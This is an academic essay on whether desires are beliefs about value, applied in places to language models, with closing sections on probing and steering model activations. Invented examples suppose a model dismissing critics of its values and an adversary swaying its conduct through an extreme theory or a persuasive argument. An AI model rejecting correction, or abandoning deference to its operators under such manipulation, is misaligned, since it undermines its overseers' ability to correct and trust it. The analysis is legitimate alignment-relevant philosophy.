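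That restriction suits someone who is still deciding how to vote, but people also have hopes about votes that are over and about events they can't influence. Nissan-Rozen also objects that the match is trivial. It results from giving an act the value 1 in exactly those states in which it is good, which Savage's axioms don't require. A Humean can fill in the table this way for a person who happens to want what is good, and differently for a person who doesn't. The anti-Humean still has to show that the second person is irrational.

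## If values are beliefs, what could count as evidence against them?

Several of the restated theses express the strength of a desire as a credence, and credences change with evidence. But an agent who satisfies such a thesis does not necessarily have values that evidence could correct, because the same formulas describe agents whose goals no evidence could change.

### A fixed goal written as a credence

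Suppose developers give a model one simple goal, to keep medical records secret. It values every world in which the records stay secret at 1 and every other world at 0, and it has no concept of goodness at all. Let G be the set of worlds in which the records stay secret. Jeffrey's formula then gives

V(A) = Σ u(w) · P(w | A) = P(G | A),

which is the formula for desire by necessity, although in this invented example G has nothing to do with goodness. Any goal with just two levels of value fits the formula in the same way, once we rescale the levels to 0 and 1.

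The model's desires still respond to facts. If it learns of a flaw in the encryption software, its credence that encryption will keep the records secret may fall from 0.95 to 0.5, which makes encrypting them less desirable. The model then changes its plans without changing its goal.

In *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, Weatherson (2018) extends the point to goals with many levels, as long as the values have upper and lower limits. He represents each possibility as a description of the facts paired with a number, which is 1 if things are good and 0 if they are not. You can then give a Humean agent beliefs about goodness by splitting her credence in each description according to how much she values it. In the hiring case, your credence that Meane would do important work if hired was 0.6, and you valued that outcome at 0.9. So you put 0.54 on "important work, and things are good" and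 0.06 on "important work, and things are not good". The other 0.4, on an outcome you valued at 0.2, splits into 0.08 and 0.32. Your credence that things are good, given that the department hires Meane, is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, which equals the desirability you started with.

The two descriptions of you still agree as you learn more facts, so neither your choices nor your reactions to factual news can show whether you value Meane's important work at 0.9 or are 90% sure it would be good.

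Whether evidence could correct a value depends on whether the agent is uncertain which worlds belong in G and treats anything as evidence about that. The secrecy model can be unsure whether the actual world is in G, but it is certain which worlds G contains. A model that wants whatever is good might instead be 70% confident that secrecy is good even when a patient's family needs the records, and evidence could raise or lower that confidence.

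A model like this has to care about goodness as such. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski reports Weatherson's objection that a similar kind of motivation is moral fetishism. Weatherson thinks people ought to care about happiness and suffering themselves, not about rightness. That may be a fair complaint about people, but a model that cared only about secrecy would have no reason to change if it learned that secrecy is the wrong thing to care about. The wish for whatever is good is itself like a basic Humean desire. Evidence could correct the model's view of what is good, but it could not remove that wish.

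### Connecting facts to values

Bradley and List defended the thesis against Lewis with a construction in which facts and values are independent, so learning facts never changes a credence in a purely evaluative proposition. This independence is a drawback for anyone who hopes to correct a value. If a model had such credences, learning every fact in medical journals and court records would not change its credence that its standard of value is right.

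This seems reasonable for most facts. In Podgorski's example, learning that a policy would raise GDP might make you more confident that the policy is right, but it wouldn't make you more confident of utilitarianism. One could read the gap between "is" and "ought" as the claim that this holds for every fact. Podgorski thinks that claim is wrong, because facts about human intuitions plausibly matter to moral theories and because people form moral beliefs by listening to others. Philosophers disagree about whether people should form moral beliefs that way.

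The actions of people who respond to moral reasons can also be evidence about value. Suppose your friend Ulrikke is wiser than you and spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. You would expect to find her at the homeless shelter if you learned that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause, and plotting with the local communists if you learned that it was the workers' revolution. Podgorski uses the case to show that beliefs about value can guide predictions, but probabilistic dependence is symmetric, so you can also reason from what Ulrikke does to which cause is worthiest. If you think the two causes equally likely to be the worthiest and trust her to choose correctly with probability 0.9, then finding her at the shelter should make you 90% confident that relieving poverty is the worthiest cause.

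Podgorski also describes an ethics professor, Heloise, who receives a box containing one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She gives equal credence to two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are swapped. If she treats the box's contents as independent of which theory is true, the expected value of opening it is −0.5. But suppose an angel who knows what is good gave her the box and truthfully told her that opening it will make something good happen. The box must then contain whichever creature the true theory favours, so opening it is certain to be worth +1. If the box instead came from a devil who truthfully promised something bad, opening it is certain to be worth −2.

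Suppose Heloise opens the box and finds an azzip. She should conclude that Theory A is true if the angel brought it, and that Theory B is true if the devil did. The azzip is evidence about value only because of what she believes about the giver.

Podgorski also concludes that a theory of what people ought to do must take account of their uncertainty about value. *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021) replies that those who think only factual uncertainty matters can escape his argument. Whichever side is right about how to act, a fact can count as evidence about value as long as the agent sees a connection between the two.

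### How much evidence it takes

Suppose developers have trained a model to believe, with credence 0.9, that deferring to its operator is good. The model also believes that a careful judge will condemn such deference with probability 0.2 if it is good and 0.8 if it is not. (The example and its numbers are invented.) After one condemnation, the model's credence that deferring is good should be

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

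A second, independent condemnation lowers the model's credence that deferring is good to 0.36. The model starts with odds of 9 to 1, and each condemnation divides the odds by four.

| Condemnations | Starting from 0.9 | Starting from 0.9999 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 1 |

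A model that starts with credence 0.9999 that deferring is good needs seven condemnations before its credence falls below one half. A model that starts with credence 1 never changes it, because it gives zero credence to deferring being bad, and conditionalization can't raise a credence of zero. The two models would still behave alike in almost every situation.

If facts and values are independent in the model's credences, the judges' verdicts have no effect either. The model then assigns the same probability to condemnation whether or not deferring is good, so its credence that deferring is good stays at 0.9 however many judges condemn deferring.

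The calculation also assumes that the judges reach their verdicts independently. If there is a 50% chance that the second judge copies the first, two condemnations lower the credence from 0.9 to 0.60 instead of 0.36.

Doubts about the judges make a much larger difference. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the judges being careful and to their verdicts being worthless, where worthless verdicts condemn deference half the time whether or not it is good. One condemnation now lowers the credence that deferring is good only from 0.9 to 0.83, and lowers the credence that the judges are careful from 0.5 to 0.34. If the model starts at 0.9999 and assumes that the judges are either all careful or all worthless, its credence that deferring is good is still above 0.997 after seven condemnations and falls below one half only after twenty. A model that is sure enough of a value will at first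 treat criticism mainly as evidence that the critics are unreliable.

A model with an uncertain belief about value also has a reason to ask for advice. Suppose it must either defer or refuse, and it assigns a value of 1 to the good option and 0 to the other. Without advice, deferring has an expected value of 0.9. If the model can first hear two independent judges it trusts to be careful, there is a 10% chance that both will say that deferring is wrong, and refusing would then have an expected value of 0.64 and deferring 0.36. Because the model would switch to refusing in that case, the advice raises the expected value to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.64 − 0.36) = 0.928. The model should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.028 to hear the advice, while a model that simply wants to defer would give up nothing.

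A Humean could reproduce this behaviour with a fixed desire to defer unless careful judges object, if its strength varied in the right way with their verdicts. Weatherson's conversion shows how to construct such a desire. So readiness to take advice doesn't prove that the value is a belief, but it shows that someone could correct the model's conduct by giving it evidence.

A link between facts and values also brings back Lewis's problem. Let A be the proposition that another copy of the model deferred yesterday. Suppose the model's credence in A is 0.5, and that A has no bearing on what a careful judge says about deference. The model then learns only that either the copy deferred or the judge did not condemn deference. Its credence that deferring is good rises from 0.9 to 0.93. But given A, that credence is still 0.9, and so is the desirability of A. In Lewis's 1996 proof, what the agent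 learned had to mention goodness, whereas here the model learns only about what the copy did and what the judge said.

Bradley and List accept that anyone who allows such correlations and wants to keep the desire-as-belief thesis must give up Invariance. The alternative is to replace the thesis with a conditional formula such as Price's, V(A) = P(Å | A), which is compatible with correlations between facts and values.

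### Changes of attitude that correct nothing

Hájek and Pettit's indexical version avoids Lewis's result by letting the content of "A is good" shift with the agent's state of mind. This makes it hard to say what correcting a value would be. On the theory that Moore called subjectivism, for instance, a model that approves of deferring is right to believe that deferring is good. If developers then retrain it to disapprove, its new belief is also true, so the retraining has not corrected a mistake.

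It is also unclear why a judge's verdict should matter to such a model, since a judge who condemns deference reports only their own disapproval. Hájek and Pettit rely here on the assumption that speakers' minds work alike, which is less likely to hold between a language model and a human judge than between two colleagues.

Other indexical theories leave more room for error. On the consequentialist theory that Hájek and Pettit describe, "right" depends on the agent's credences, but "good" means the same thing for everyone. They grant that on most accounts people can be mistaken about what is good, so a judge could give the model evidence about goodness. But the proposition this evidence bears on has a fixed content, so if the model's desires have to match its credence in that proposition, Lewis's proof applies again.

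Bradley and Stefánsson's repair has a similar difficulty. In it, the worlds at each level of goodness change as the agent's desires change. Bradley and Stefánsson say that an anti-Humean could accept such shifts and add that changes in the agent's normative beliefs often explain them. If so, evidence would have to correct those normative beliefs, and their content must stay the same while the agent learns.

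### Learning from an argument

Developers might also hope to change a model's values by giving it an argument, without telling it anything new about the world. Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for this. It treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so every logical truth is the same proposition, the set of all worlds, and every rational agent is certain of it. If an argument is valid, the claim that its premises imply its conclusion is a logical truth, so a rational agent learns nothing from hearing it. In effect, a Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs.

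Real reasoners have not noticed every logical connection between their beliefs, so a more realistic account has to let them discover these connections. Let D be the claim that deferring to the operator is always good. Let Q be the claim that operators sometimes give orders to deceive patients, and that obeying such an order is not good. D and Q can't both be true, but suppose a language model has never noticed the conflict and treats them as independent, with credences of 0.9 in D and 0.6 in Q.

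| Possibility | Before the argument | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| D & Q | 0.54 | 0 |
| D & ¬Q | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| ¬D & Q | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| ¬D & ¬Q | 0.04 | 0.09 |

When someone points out the conflict, the model rules out the top row and rescales the rest. Its credence in D falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while its credence in the premises drops from 0.6 to 0.13. If its credence in the premises had started at 0.95, its credence in D would have fallen to 0.31. A valid argument shows only that the model can't keep both D and Q. Which one it gives up depends on how confident it was in each, so an argument against a firmly implanted value may mainly lead the model to reject one of the premises.

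Because part of Q is a fact about what operators do, the table implies that the model could respond to the argument by becoming more confident that operators never order deception, even though it has learned nothing about operators. Weatherson gives a simpler example of the problem. An agent is unsure whether some proposition is true and equally unsure whether things are good, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. An argument by analogy then convinces her that it would be good for the proposition to be true. If she rules out "true, and things are not good" and rescales, her credence that the proposition is true falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but an argument that something would be good shouldn't make it seem less likely.

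One response is that people don't learn about morality by conditionalization. Weatherson thinks this is only a weak reason to doubt that attitudes to value are beliefs, because beliefs about who one is and what time it is don't change by conditionalization either.

The other response is to have each possibility specify, for every description of the facts, whether it would be good if true, including descriptions that are false in that possibility. Weatherson's agent then has eight equally likely possibilities. The argument rules out the four in which it would be bad for the proposition to be true, and her credence that it is true stays at 1/2. Bradley and List's combinations of factual and evaluative states have the same structure. This response also works for the argument about deference if D is the claim that deferring would be good even if the operator ordered deception. The premise about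 what operators do is then unnecessary.

Weatherson worries that the richer possibilities distinguish between states of mind that produce the same behaviour. This is a problem for functionalists, who hold that what a mental state is depends on what it does. The problem may be smaller than he suggests. Imagine two models that are each 50% confident that deferring is good and 50% confident that secrecy is good. The first thinks that either both are good or both are bad, and the second thinks that exactly one is good. They may behave identically now, but if an argument convinced them that deferring is good, the first would conclude that secrecy is good and the second that it is bad.

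It matters a lot how much of morality we can discover by reasoning. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, holds that moral and other normative facts are accessible in principle, whereas some ordinary facts may not be. If he is right, ignorance about value may be like ignorance of the factors of a very large number. An ideal reasoner would know the answer, but a real one may need a lot of time or someone else's help to find it.

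The existence of a persuasive argument can also be evidence in the ordinary sense, because honest inquirers may be more likely to find one when its conclusion is true. If they find a convincing case against deference with probability 0.8 when deference is not good and 0.2 when it is, hearing such a case should change the model's credence as much as one careful judge's condemnation. But if the argument comes from someone who was looking for anything that would persuade the model, and who would have succeeded 95% of the time whether or not deference is good, its existence is no evidence either way. The model's credence should then stay at 0.9, unless the content of the argument gives it another reason to change.

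### Acting on an uncertain belief about value

A model with revisable values will often have to act before it has worked out what is good. Philosophers disagree about whether people should allow for such moral uncertainty as they allow for uncertainty about facts. Weatherson thinks they should not. He once believed that Lewis's proof showed the opposing view to be incoherent, but he withdrew that claim in his 2018 slides.

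He explains why with a case in which an agent, Hero, must choose between actions A and B. The probability that A is good is 0.5, and the probability that B is good is 0.9. But Hero is such a good judge of actions like A that if she does A, it is certain to be good. You should therefore hope that she does A. Yet it would be strange for Hero to choose A because her choosing it would be evidence that A is good. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, and Weatherson (2019), in *Desire as Belief and Moral Newcomb Problems*, calls such cases moral Newcomb problems. An evidential theorist tells Hero to do A, because the probability that A is good, given that she does it, is 1. A causal theorist tells her to do B, because its unconditional probability of being good is higher.

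Lewis's proof combines the equation V(A) = P(Å) with the evidential formula for desirability. Evidential theorists of moral uncertainty reject the equation and causal theorists reject the formula, so Weatherson concludes that nobody accepts all the premises. His defence of the evidential view is secure because that view uses Price's formula, which Lewis accepted as consistent. His defence of the causal view is weaker. He admits he has not worked out how to understand Å in a causal theory, and Williams found that the causal thesis also leads to contradiction on two of the three definitions he considered.

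A language model could face the same puzzle as Hero. If it trusts that its developers trained it well, its inclination to defer is some evidence that deferring is good. But a model that reasoned this way about each choice could approve of almost anything it felt inclined to do.

The most familiar rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each moral theory assigns a number to each option, and you average the numbers for each option, weighted by your credence in each theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a lottery winner deciding whether to give the money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that rates the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory favouring one's family that rates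 the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so under this rule the winner should give to the charity.

Makins objects that the rule ignores what the winner wants. In its place he proposes expected desirability,

ED(A) = Σ d(A | T) · P(T),

where d(A | T) is how much the agent would want A on the supposition that theory T is true. Suppose the winner would want the charity to have the money to degree 70 and the family to degree 50 if the impartial theory is true, and to degrees 40 and 60 if the other theory is. With the same credences as before, the family now wins by 56 to 52. If an argument raises the winner's credence in the impartial theory to 0.6, the charity wins by 58 to 54. But a winner who would want 40 for the charity and 60 for the family whichever theory is true will choose the family whatever the argument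 does to those credences.

On this account, changing what someone believes about value may not change what they do. Makins allows that someone who cares little about morality may deserve moral criticism, and may perhaps be failing to respond to her reasons. But she is not failing at instrumental rationality, which is choosing good means to one's ends. An anti-Humean would reply that desires have to match beliefs about value, and Makins distinguishes two versions of this reply. On weak motivational internalism, a moral judgement always provides some motivation, which other desires may outweigh. On strong motivational internalism, that motivation overrides every other desire.

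Makins concedes that his account, combined with the strong version, is open to "swamping", in which a theory the agent thinks very unlikely determines what she does because the stakes are so high on that theory. Suppose a model is 99% confident of a theory on which deferring is better than refusing by 1, and gives 1% credence to a theory on which refusing is better by 1,000. If its desires have to match the values each theory assigns, refusing has the higher expected value by about 9. Someone could then change the model's conduct just by raising its credence in an extreme theory to 1%. The simple desire-as-belief thesis prevents this by keeping all values between 0 and 1, so that no theory can put more than 1 at stake. A model whose desires are separate from its moral beliefs could also resist swamping, but it might become convinced that deferring is wrong and go on deferring.

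## Do human desires respond to evidence as beliefs do?

Lewis and his critics argue about ideally rational agents, but some philosophers hold that ordinary people's desires are beliefs too. They argue for this partly on the grounds that these desires respond to evidence. A person who learns that something isn't worth having does sometimes stop wanting it. But a person can also go on wanting something after she has stopped believing it is good in any way, and some people may hold beliefs about value that never motivate them. A theory of desire has to account for all three patterns.

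### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory (2017) argued in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that to desire to do something is just to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. A normative reason is anything that counts in favour of an action, and it need not be moral. If you have lost your scarf and believe this gives you a reason to buy another today, on this theory you want to buy one.

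Gregory defends the theory in *Desire as Belief* (2021). A belief about your reasons counts as a desire only if it disposes you to act, though other things may stop you. As Milona explains in a review of the book in *Mind*, your belief that a friend has reason to phone her mother is not a desire, because it concerns her reasons and does not dispose you to do anything. Basing the theory on reasons instead of goodness also helps explain how people can want what is bad. Satan, for example, wants to do evil and knows that it is evil, but he can still believe that he has reasons to do it.

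On this theory, the strength of a desire depends on how weighty you believe the reason to be, not on how sure you are that there is one. That avoids the problem with Ann and Bob, the drowning friends. You can be equally sure that you have a reason to rescue Ann and a reason to rescue both, while believing that the reason to rescue both is twice as weighty. The theory does not by itself avoid Lewis's proof, because people are often unsure how weighty a reason is. If the strength of their desire is then the weight they expect, the theory is close to the graded thesis that Lewis also attacked. Gregory (2018), in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, refers readers to replies to Lewis, including those by Price, by Bradley and List, and by Bradley and Stefánsson. These replies do not all defend the same formula, so Gregory would still have to choose between them.

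### When the desire goes with the belief

Suppose you want a cup of coffee. You remember that it would be your third before noon, realise that it would make you feel sick, and no longer want it. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, uses this case to illustrate Gregory's argument before criticising it. If your desire was a belief that you had a reason to drink the coffee, it vanished because you found evidence against that belief.

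Gregory makes the same point about larger decisions. Someone could stop you wanting to vote Conservative by showing you that there are no good reasons to. If a friend asks whether you want a spare plane ticket to China, you think about the sights, the food and the weather, which are facts about the trip and not about your state of mind.

A Humean can explain the coffee equally well. You wanted it because you expected to enjoy it, and you stopped wanting it when you no longer expected to, as Hume's man stops wanting a fruit when he learns that it isn't delicious. Your basic desire for enjoyment never changed. To favour Gregory over Hume, we would need a person who wants something for its own sake and stops wanting it when an argument convinces her that it is worthless, even though she has learned no new facts about it.

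According to Milona, Gregory answers that many desires are neither clearly basic nor clearly instrumental. Many people want to be healthy without having settled whether they want health for its own sake or for what it lets them do. Reasoning can turn such a desire into one or the other, and Gregory concludes that reasoning can change desires of every kind. This conclusion seems stronger than the premise, since working out why you want health is not the same as losing the desire through argument.

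If Gregory's argument works, it counts more strongly against the view that desires are appearances of value. On this view, which Oddie and others defend, when you want the coffee, it seems good to you in roughly the way a wall looks red. An appearance is not a belief, because a stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines have the same length, but one looks longer because its arrowheads point inwards while the other's point outwards. It still looks longer after you measure them both. If wanting coffee were like this, remembering that it was your third cup should have made no difference.

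Gregory says that appearances survive deliberation and testimony, whereas desires often do not. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but friends and reviewers had told him the film was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked dull, but he had heard that the film was superb, and he wanted to see it enough to make sacrifices.

In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* Gregory uses the Müller-Lyer lines for a separate argument. Suppose you have measured the lines and someone offers you a bet on which is longer. The rational bet depends on what you believe about their lengths, not on how they look. But what it is rational to do does depend on what you want, so a desire cannot be a mere appearance. He adds that desires, unlike appearances, can be irrational. If you prefer taking the train to a conference over flying, flying over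 staying at home, and staying at home over taking the train, your preferences are irrational. But if line A looked longer to you than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, you would only be suffering from a strange illusion.

McCormack defends the appearance view by arguing that evidence can change appearances indirectly, by changing the states of mind that a desire depends on. Nobody can want coffee for its taste without some idea of what it tastes like, so a desire depends on beliefs, perceptions, imaginings or other states that represent what the thing would be like. McCormack calls these its representational basis. A separate capacity then lets you feel, rather than infer, what is good or bad in the thing as you represent it. Suppose you imagine the coffee and want it, then remember that you have just brushed your teeth. You now imagine coffee mixed with mint, which repels you,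 and you no longer want it.

McCormack thinks ordinary seeing can work this way too. Giulia walks through a eucalypt forest and sees the round-leaved saplings as a different species from the long-leaved mature trees. When Valentina explains that the leaves change shape as the tree grows, Giulia comes to see the saplings as young trees of the same species.

Gregory had considered a similar reply and objected that beliefs affect perception only by brute causation. If someone tells you there are snakes nearby, vines may start to look like snakes, but the same may happen if someone tells you there are no snakes. Giulia's case seems different because her experience changes in the direction the evidence supports.

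The film examples are harder for McCormack to explain. If a friend says only that *The King's Speech* is superb, you learn almost nothing about what watching it would be like, so you have little to imagine differently. Yet you may now want to see it. McCormack could say that you imagine enjoying it. But you would imagine that only because you had come to believe the film is good, which makes it less clear why the desire needs the imagining as well as the belief.

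### Desires that outlast the belief

The appearance view better explains desires that persist despite contrary beliefs. You may still want a third coffee even though you fully believe that it will make you sick and that you won't enjoy it. On McCormack's account, the capacity that picks out value works independently of your beliefs, so it may fail to register how bad mint and coffee taste together, or respond to something that only resembles a good thing. McCormack suggests that it responds especially easily to pleasure, which would explain why bodily desires are among the hardest to change.

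Gregory replies that beliefs can be stubborn too. Someone who has quit a Wednesday yoga class after many years may still find herself believing, out of habit, that she has yoga on Wednesday. Another person may judge that planes are completely safe and still check whether the wings look wobbly.

McCormack accepts that beliefs and desires differ only in degree in how they respond to evidence, but thinks the difference is large and systematic. It is odd for a belief to survive clear evidence against it, but few people expect a craving to vanish as soon as someone gives them a reason to drop it. Gregory could say that desires resist evidence more than other beliefs do because they are linked to motivation. McCormack answers that Gregory would then need a separate account of how reasoning controls motivation, which his theory was supposed to provide.

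Archer, in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, objects that Gregory's theory implies that too many people are irrational. The theory can allow that a smoker rationally wants a cigarette and also wants not to have one, because she can consistently believe that there are reasons on both sides. But someone might believe that there is never a reason to do what is morally wrong, and that it would be wrong to sabotage a colleague's project out of resentment, yet feel briefly tempted to do it and be horrified at the thought. On Gregory's theory, this desire is a belief that there is a reason to sabotage the project, which contradicts the person's other beliefs. Archer thinks that acting on the temptation could be irrational, but merely feeling it is not. The same objection applies to the view that desires are beliefs about what is good.

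Gregory accepts that desires people consciously reject are irrational, as stubborn beliefs are. Milona tests this answer with a more extreme case. Someone who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. They know the paint would taste awful and are convinced there is no reason to drink it, but they feel strongly drawn to it. If this feeling is a desire, Gregory has to say that the person also believes there is a weighty reason to drink the paint. Milona finds it implausible that anyone in this situation is so incoherent.

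Gregory could deny that the attraction is a desire. He already separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, since someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting food. He also suggests that a heroin addict who sees very little reason to take the drug may act partly from a compulsion or drive. These distinctions are plausible, but if he classifies every want that doesn't respond to evidence as a drive, the claim that desires respond to evidence becomes true by definition.

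Allan Hazlett argues that a person can have a mistaken desire without being irrational. In *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (Hazlett 2024), he argues that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief, so a desire is accurate only if its object is good. He thinks desires can be irrational, but he denies that it is irrational to want something you believe is not good. Belief is different in this respect, since it is obviously irrational to believe something you believe is not true. On this view, someone tempted to sabotage a colleague's project has an inaccurate desire but need not be irrational.

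Hazlett uses this difference between desire and belief to answer what he calls the problem of nihilism. If someone concludes that nothing matters, it seems irrational for her to go on caring about anything. In a review of the book, Gregory (2026) explains that the problem is puzzling because it might still seem all right to have some desires even if nothing were good. The problem is at least as pressing for Gregory's own theory, which implies that a nihilist who believes there are no reasons to do anything contradicts herself whenever she wants something.

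An earlier paper, Hazlett's *Desire That Amounts to Knowledge*, argues that a desire can amount to knowing that something is good even if the person does not believe that it is. Huckleberry Finn is a familiar example of someone whose feelings are a better guide than his principles. He thinks he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't. If Hazlett is right, a desire that conflicts with a belief may be accurate while the belief is false, so a desire is not always at fault when argument fails to remove it.

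Research on the brain suggests another reason desires may lag behind beliefs. When a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice, brain cells that release dopamine become more active. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the cells respond to the light instead, and their activity dips if the juice doesn't arrive. On the standard interpretation, they signal the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got, and the brain learns from this signal.

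In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder uses this research to explain what desire is. He argues that you want something for its own sake if your brain treats it as a reward, meaning that perceiving or thinking that you have it contributes to the learning signal. On this theory, motivation and pleasure are typical effects of desire. Believing that something is good is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting it, so Schroeder rejects cognitivist theories, on which desires are beliefs or other representations of value.

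Peter Railton, who also draws on research about learning, argues that desires change through learning. On his account, wanting something involves a positive feeling towards the idea of it, and this feeling guides your efforts to get it. If the thing turns out worse than the feeling led you to expect, the feeling weakens, much as your confidence in a belief weakens when its predictions fail. A desire can therefore respond to evidence without being a belief about value.

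A simple model of reward learning moves the expected reward part of the way towards the actual reward each time:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (actual reward − old expectation).

Suppose you expect coffee from your usual café to be worth 0.8, but under a new owner it is worth only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.3, your expectation falls to 0.62 after one cup and to 0.49 after two. A friend could convince you at once that the coffee is now bad, but if your desire followed only this rule, you would keep wanting it for some time.

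The rule can't be the whole explanation, because the third coffee of the morning lost its appeal before you tasted it. A reward theorist can reply that you wanted the coffee only as a means to pleasure, and that your beliefs determine what counts as a means. This is the Humean explanation again, with the reward system in place of Hume's basic desires.

### Beliefs about value that move nobody

Archer's other objection concerns Sam, a student diagnosed with psychopathy who enjoys torturing small animals and feels no empathy or guilt. Arguments in a philosophy course convince him that he has a reason not to do what is morally forbidden. By the end of term he is completely sure that he has a reason to stop torturing animals, but he has no desire to stop. Archer argues that anyone who is completely sure of something believes it, so Sam has the belief without the desire.

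Gregory had already discussed people who seem not to want what they believe they have reason to do. Someone who insists she doesn't want to go to the dentist may still tell the receptionist that she wants an appointment, so she probably meant only that she doesn't want the pain. Gregory argues that a smoker who knows she has very good reasons to quit does want to, but can't motivate herself. He says desire has the power to motivate people but doesn't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

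Archer replies that neither explanation fits Sam. We have no reason to think that Sam is speaking loosely, and although a desire may sometimes fail to motivate, people who are entirely unmotivated to do something usually have no desire to do it.

Archer grants that Sam's case does not threaten a weaker theory on which all desires are beliefs about reasons but some beliefs about reasons are not desires. Gregory's theory seems to allow for this, since it requires a link to motivation that he could say Sam's belief lacks. But that answer would weaken one of the main arguments in his book. As Milona presents it, the argument is that only desires motivate and beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate, so these beliefs must be desires. Gregory accepts that a soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy and yet feel no motivation, but he holds that such a belief still disposes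 its owner to act. If Sam's belief does not do even that, something other than its content must explain why the same belief moves other people, and a Humean will say that they have a desire Sam lacks.

Schroeder would look for the missing element in the reward system. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply dopamine to parts of the brain involved in selecting movements. People with severe Parkinson's may be unable to start moving, even when they can still judge what would be worth doing. This is evidence against any theory on which a judgement about value can produce action without the reward system. It is less damaging to Gregory, who can say that these patients want to move but the disease stops the desire from having its usual effect. Schroeder needs a similar explanation, because a patient who cannot stand up may want very much to do so.

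We could test whether a belief about value moves someone by changing the belief and watching what the person does. If a second philosophy course persuaded Sam that he had no reason to spare animals, he would presumably behave as before. This test rarely isolates a single belief in people, because an argument that changes one belief usually changes others and may also change feelings. Researchers can intervene more directly on the internal states of a language model, so it is easier to find out whether a model shows any of the same three patterns.

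## Do language models hold beliefs about what is good, and do those beliefs drive what they do?

A language model can believe that something is good only if it can have beliefs at all. Economists often find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains tomorrow than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. However, researchers can read and change any number inside the model.

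The most relevant numbers here are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. The model passes each word through a series of layers, and each layer revises a long list of numbers that represents the word in its context. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier words. To find out what the activations represent, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the activations to predict, for example, whether a sentence is true. The simplest probes use a single direction in the space of possible activations, along which true sentences lie further than false ones. Researchers can then steer the model by pushing its activations along that direction, and see whether its behaviour changes.

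### What makes an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. One of them, accuracy, requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If they are not, true beliefs can't explain the model's success. But an accurate probe may be tracking something other than truth that happens to coincide with it in the test sentences, such as what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

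Coherence requires that the readings roughly obey logic and probability, extend to compound sentences, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should be confident that it is either even or odd. Coherence alone is too weak to show that the readings measure the model's beliefs, since readings that tracked whether most Westerners believe a sentence would pass many of the same checks.

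Uniformity requires that one probe work across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Use requires that the model use the state to produce its output. Researchers test this by changing the state. If shifting the model's state for "Paris is in France" towards "false" makes the model answer questions about Paris wrongly, it was probably using that state.

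Accuracy is hard to apply to values. Herrmann and Levinstein leave disputed claims out of the test, such as whether humans have free will, because nobody can check the answers. Most interesting claims about value are disputed too. Researchers could test easy ones, such as that torturing children for fun is wrong, but the true answer to these is also what nearly everyone says and what developers reward, so a correct reading doesn't show which of the three the model represents.

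### How well factual beliefs meet the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to factual statements. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass between layers and on those of single attention heads. Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. The models were only moderately coherent. Results were most encouraging for single attention heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including a minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

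Other work suggests why coherence lags behind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative sentences and tested them on the same sentences with "not" added. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, where probes trained on simple statements also work on logical combinations of them. It leaves open whether the models use these directions.

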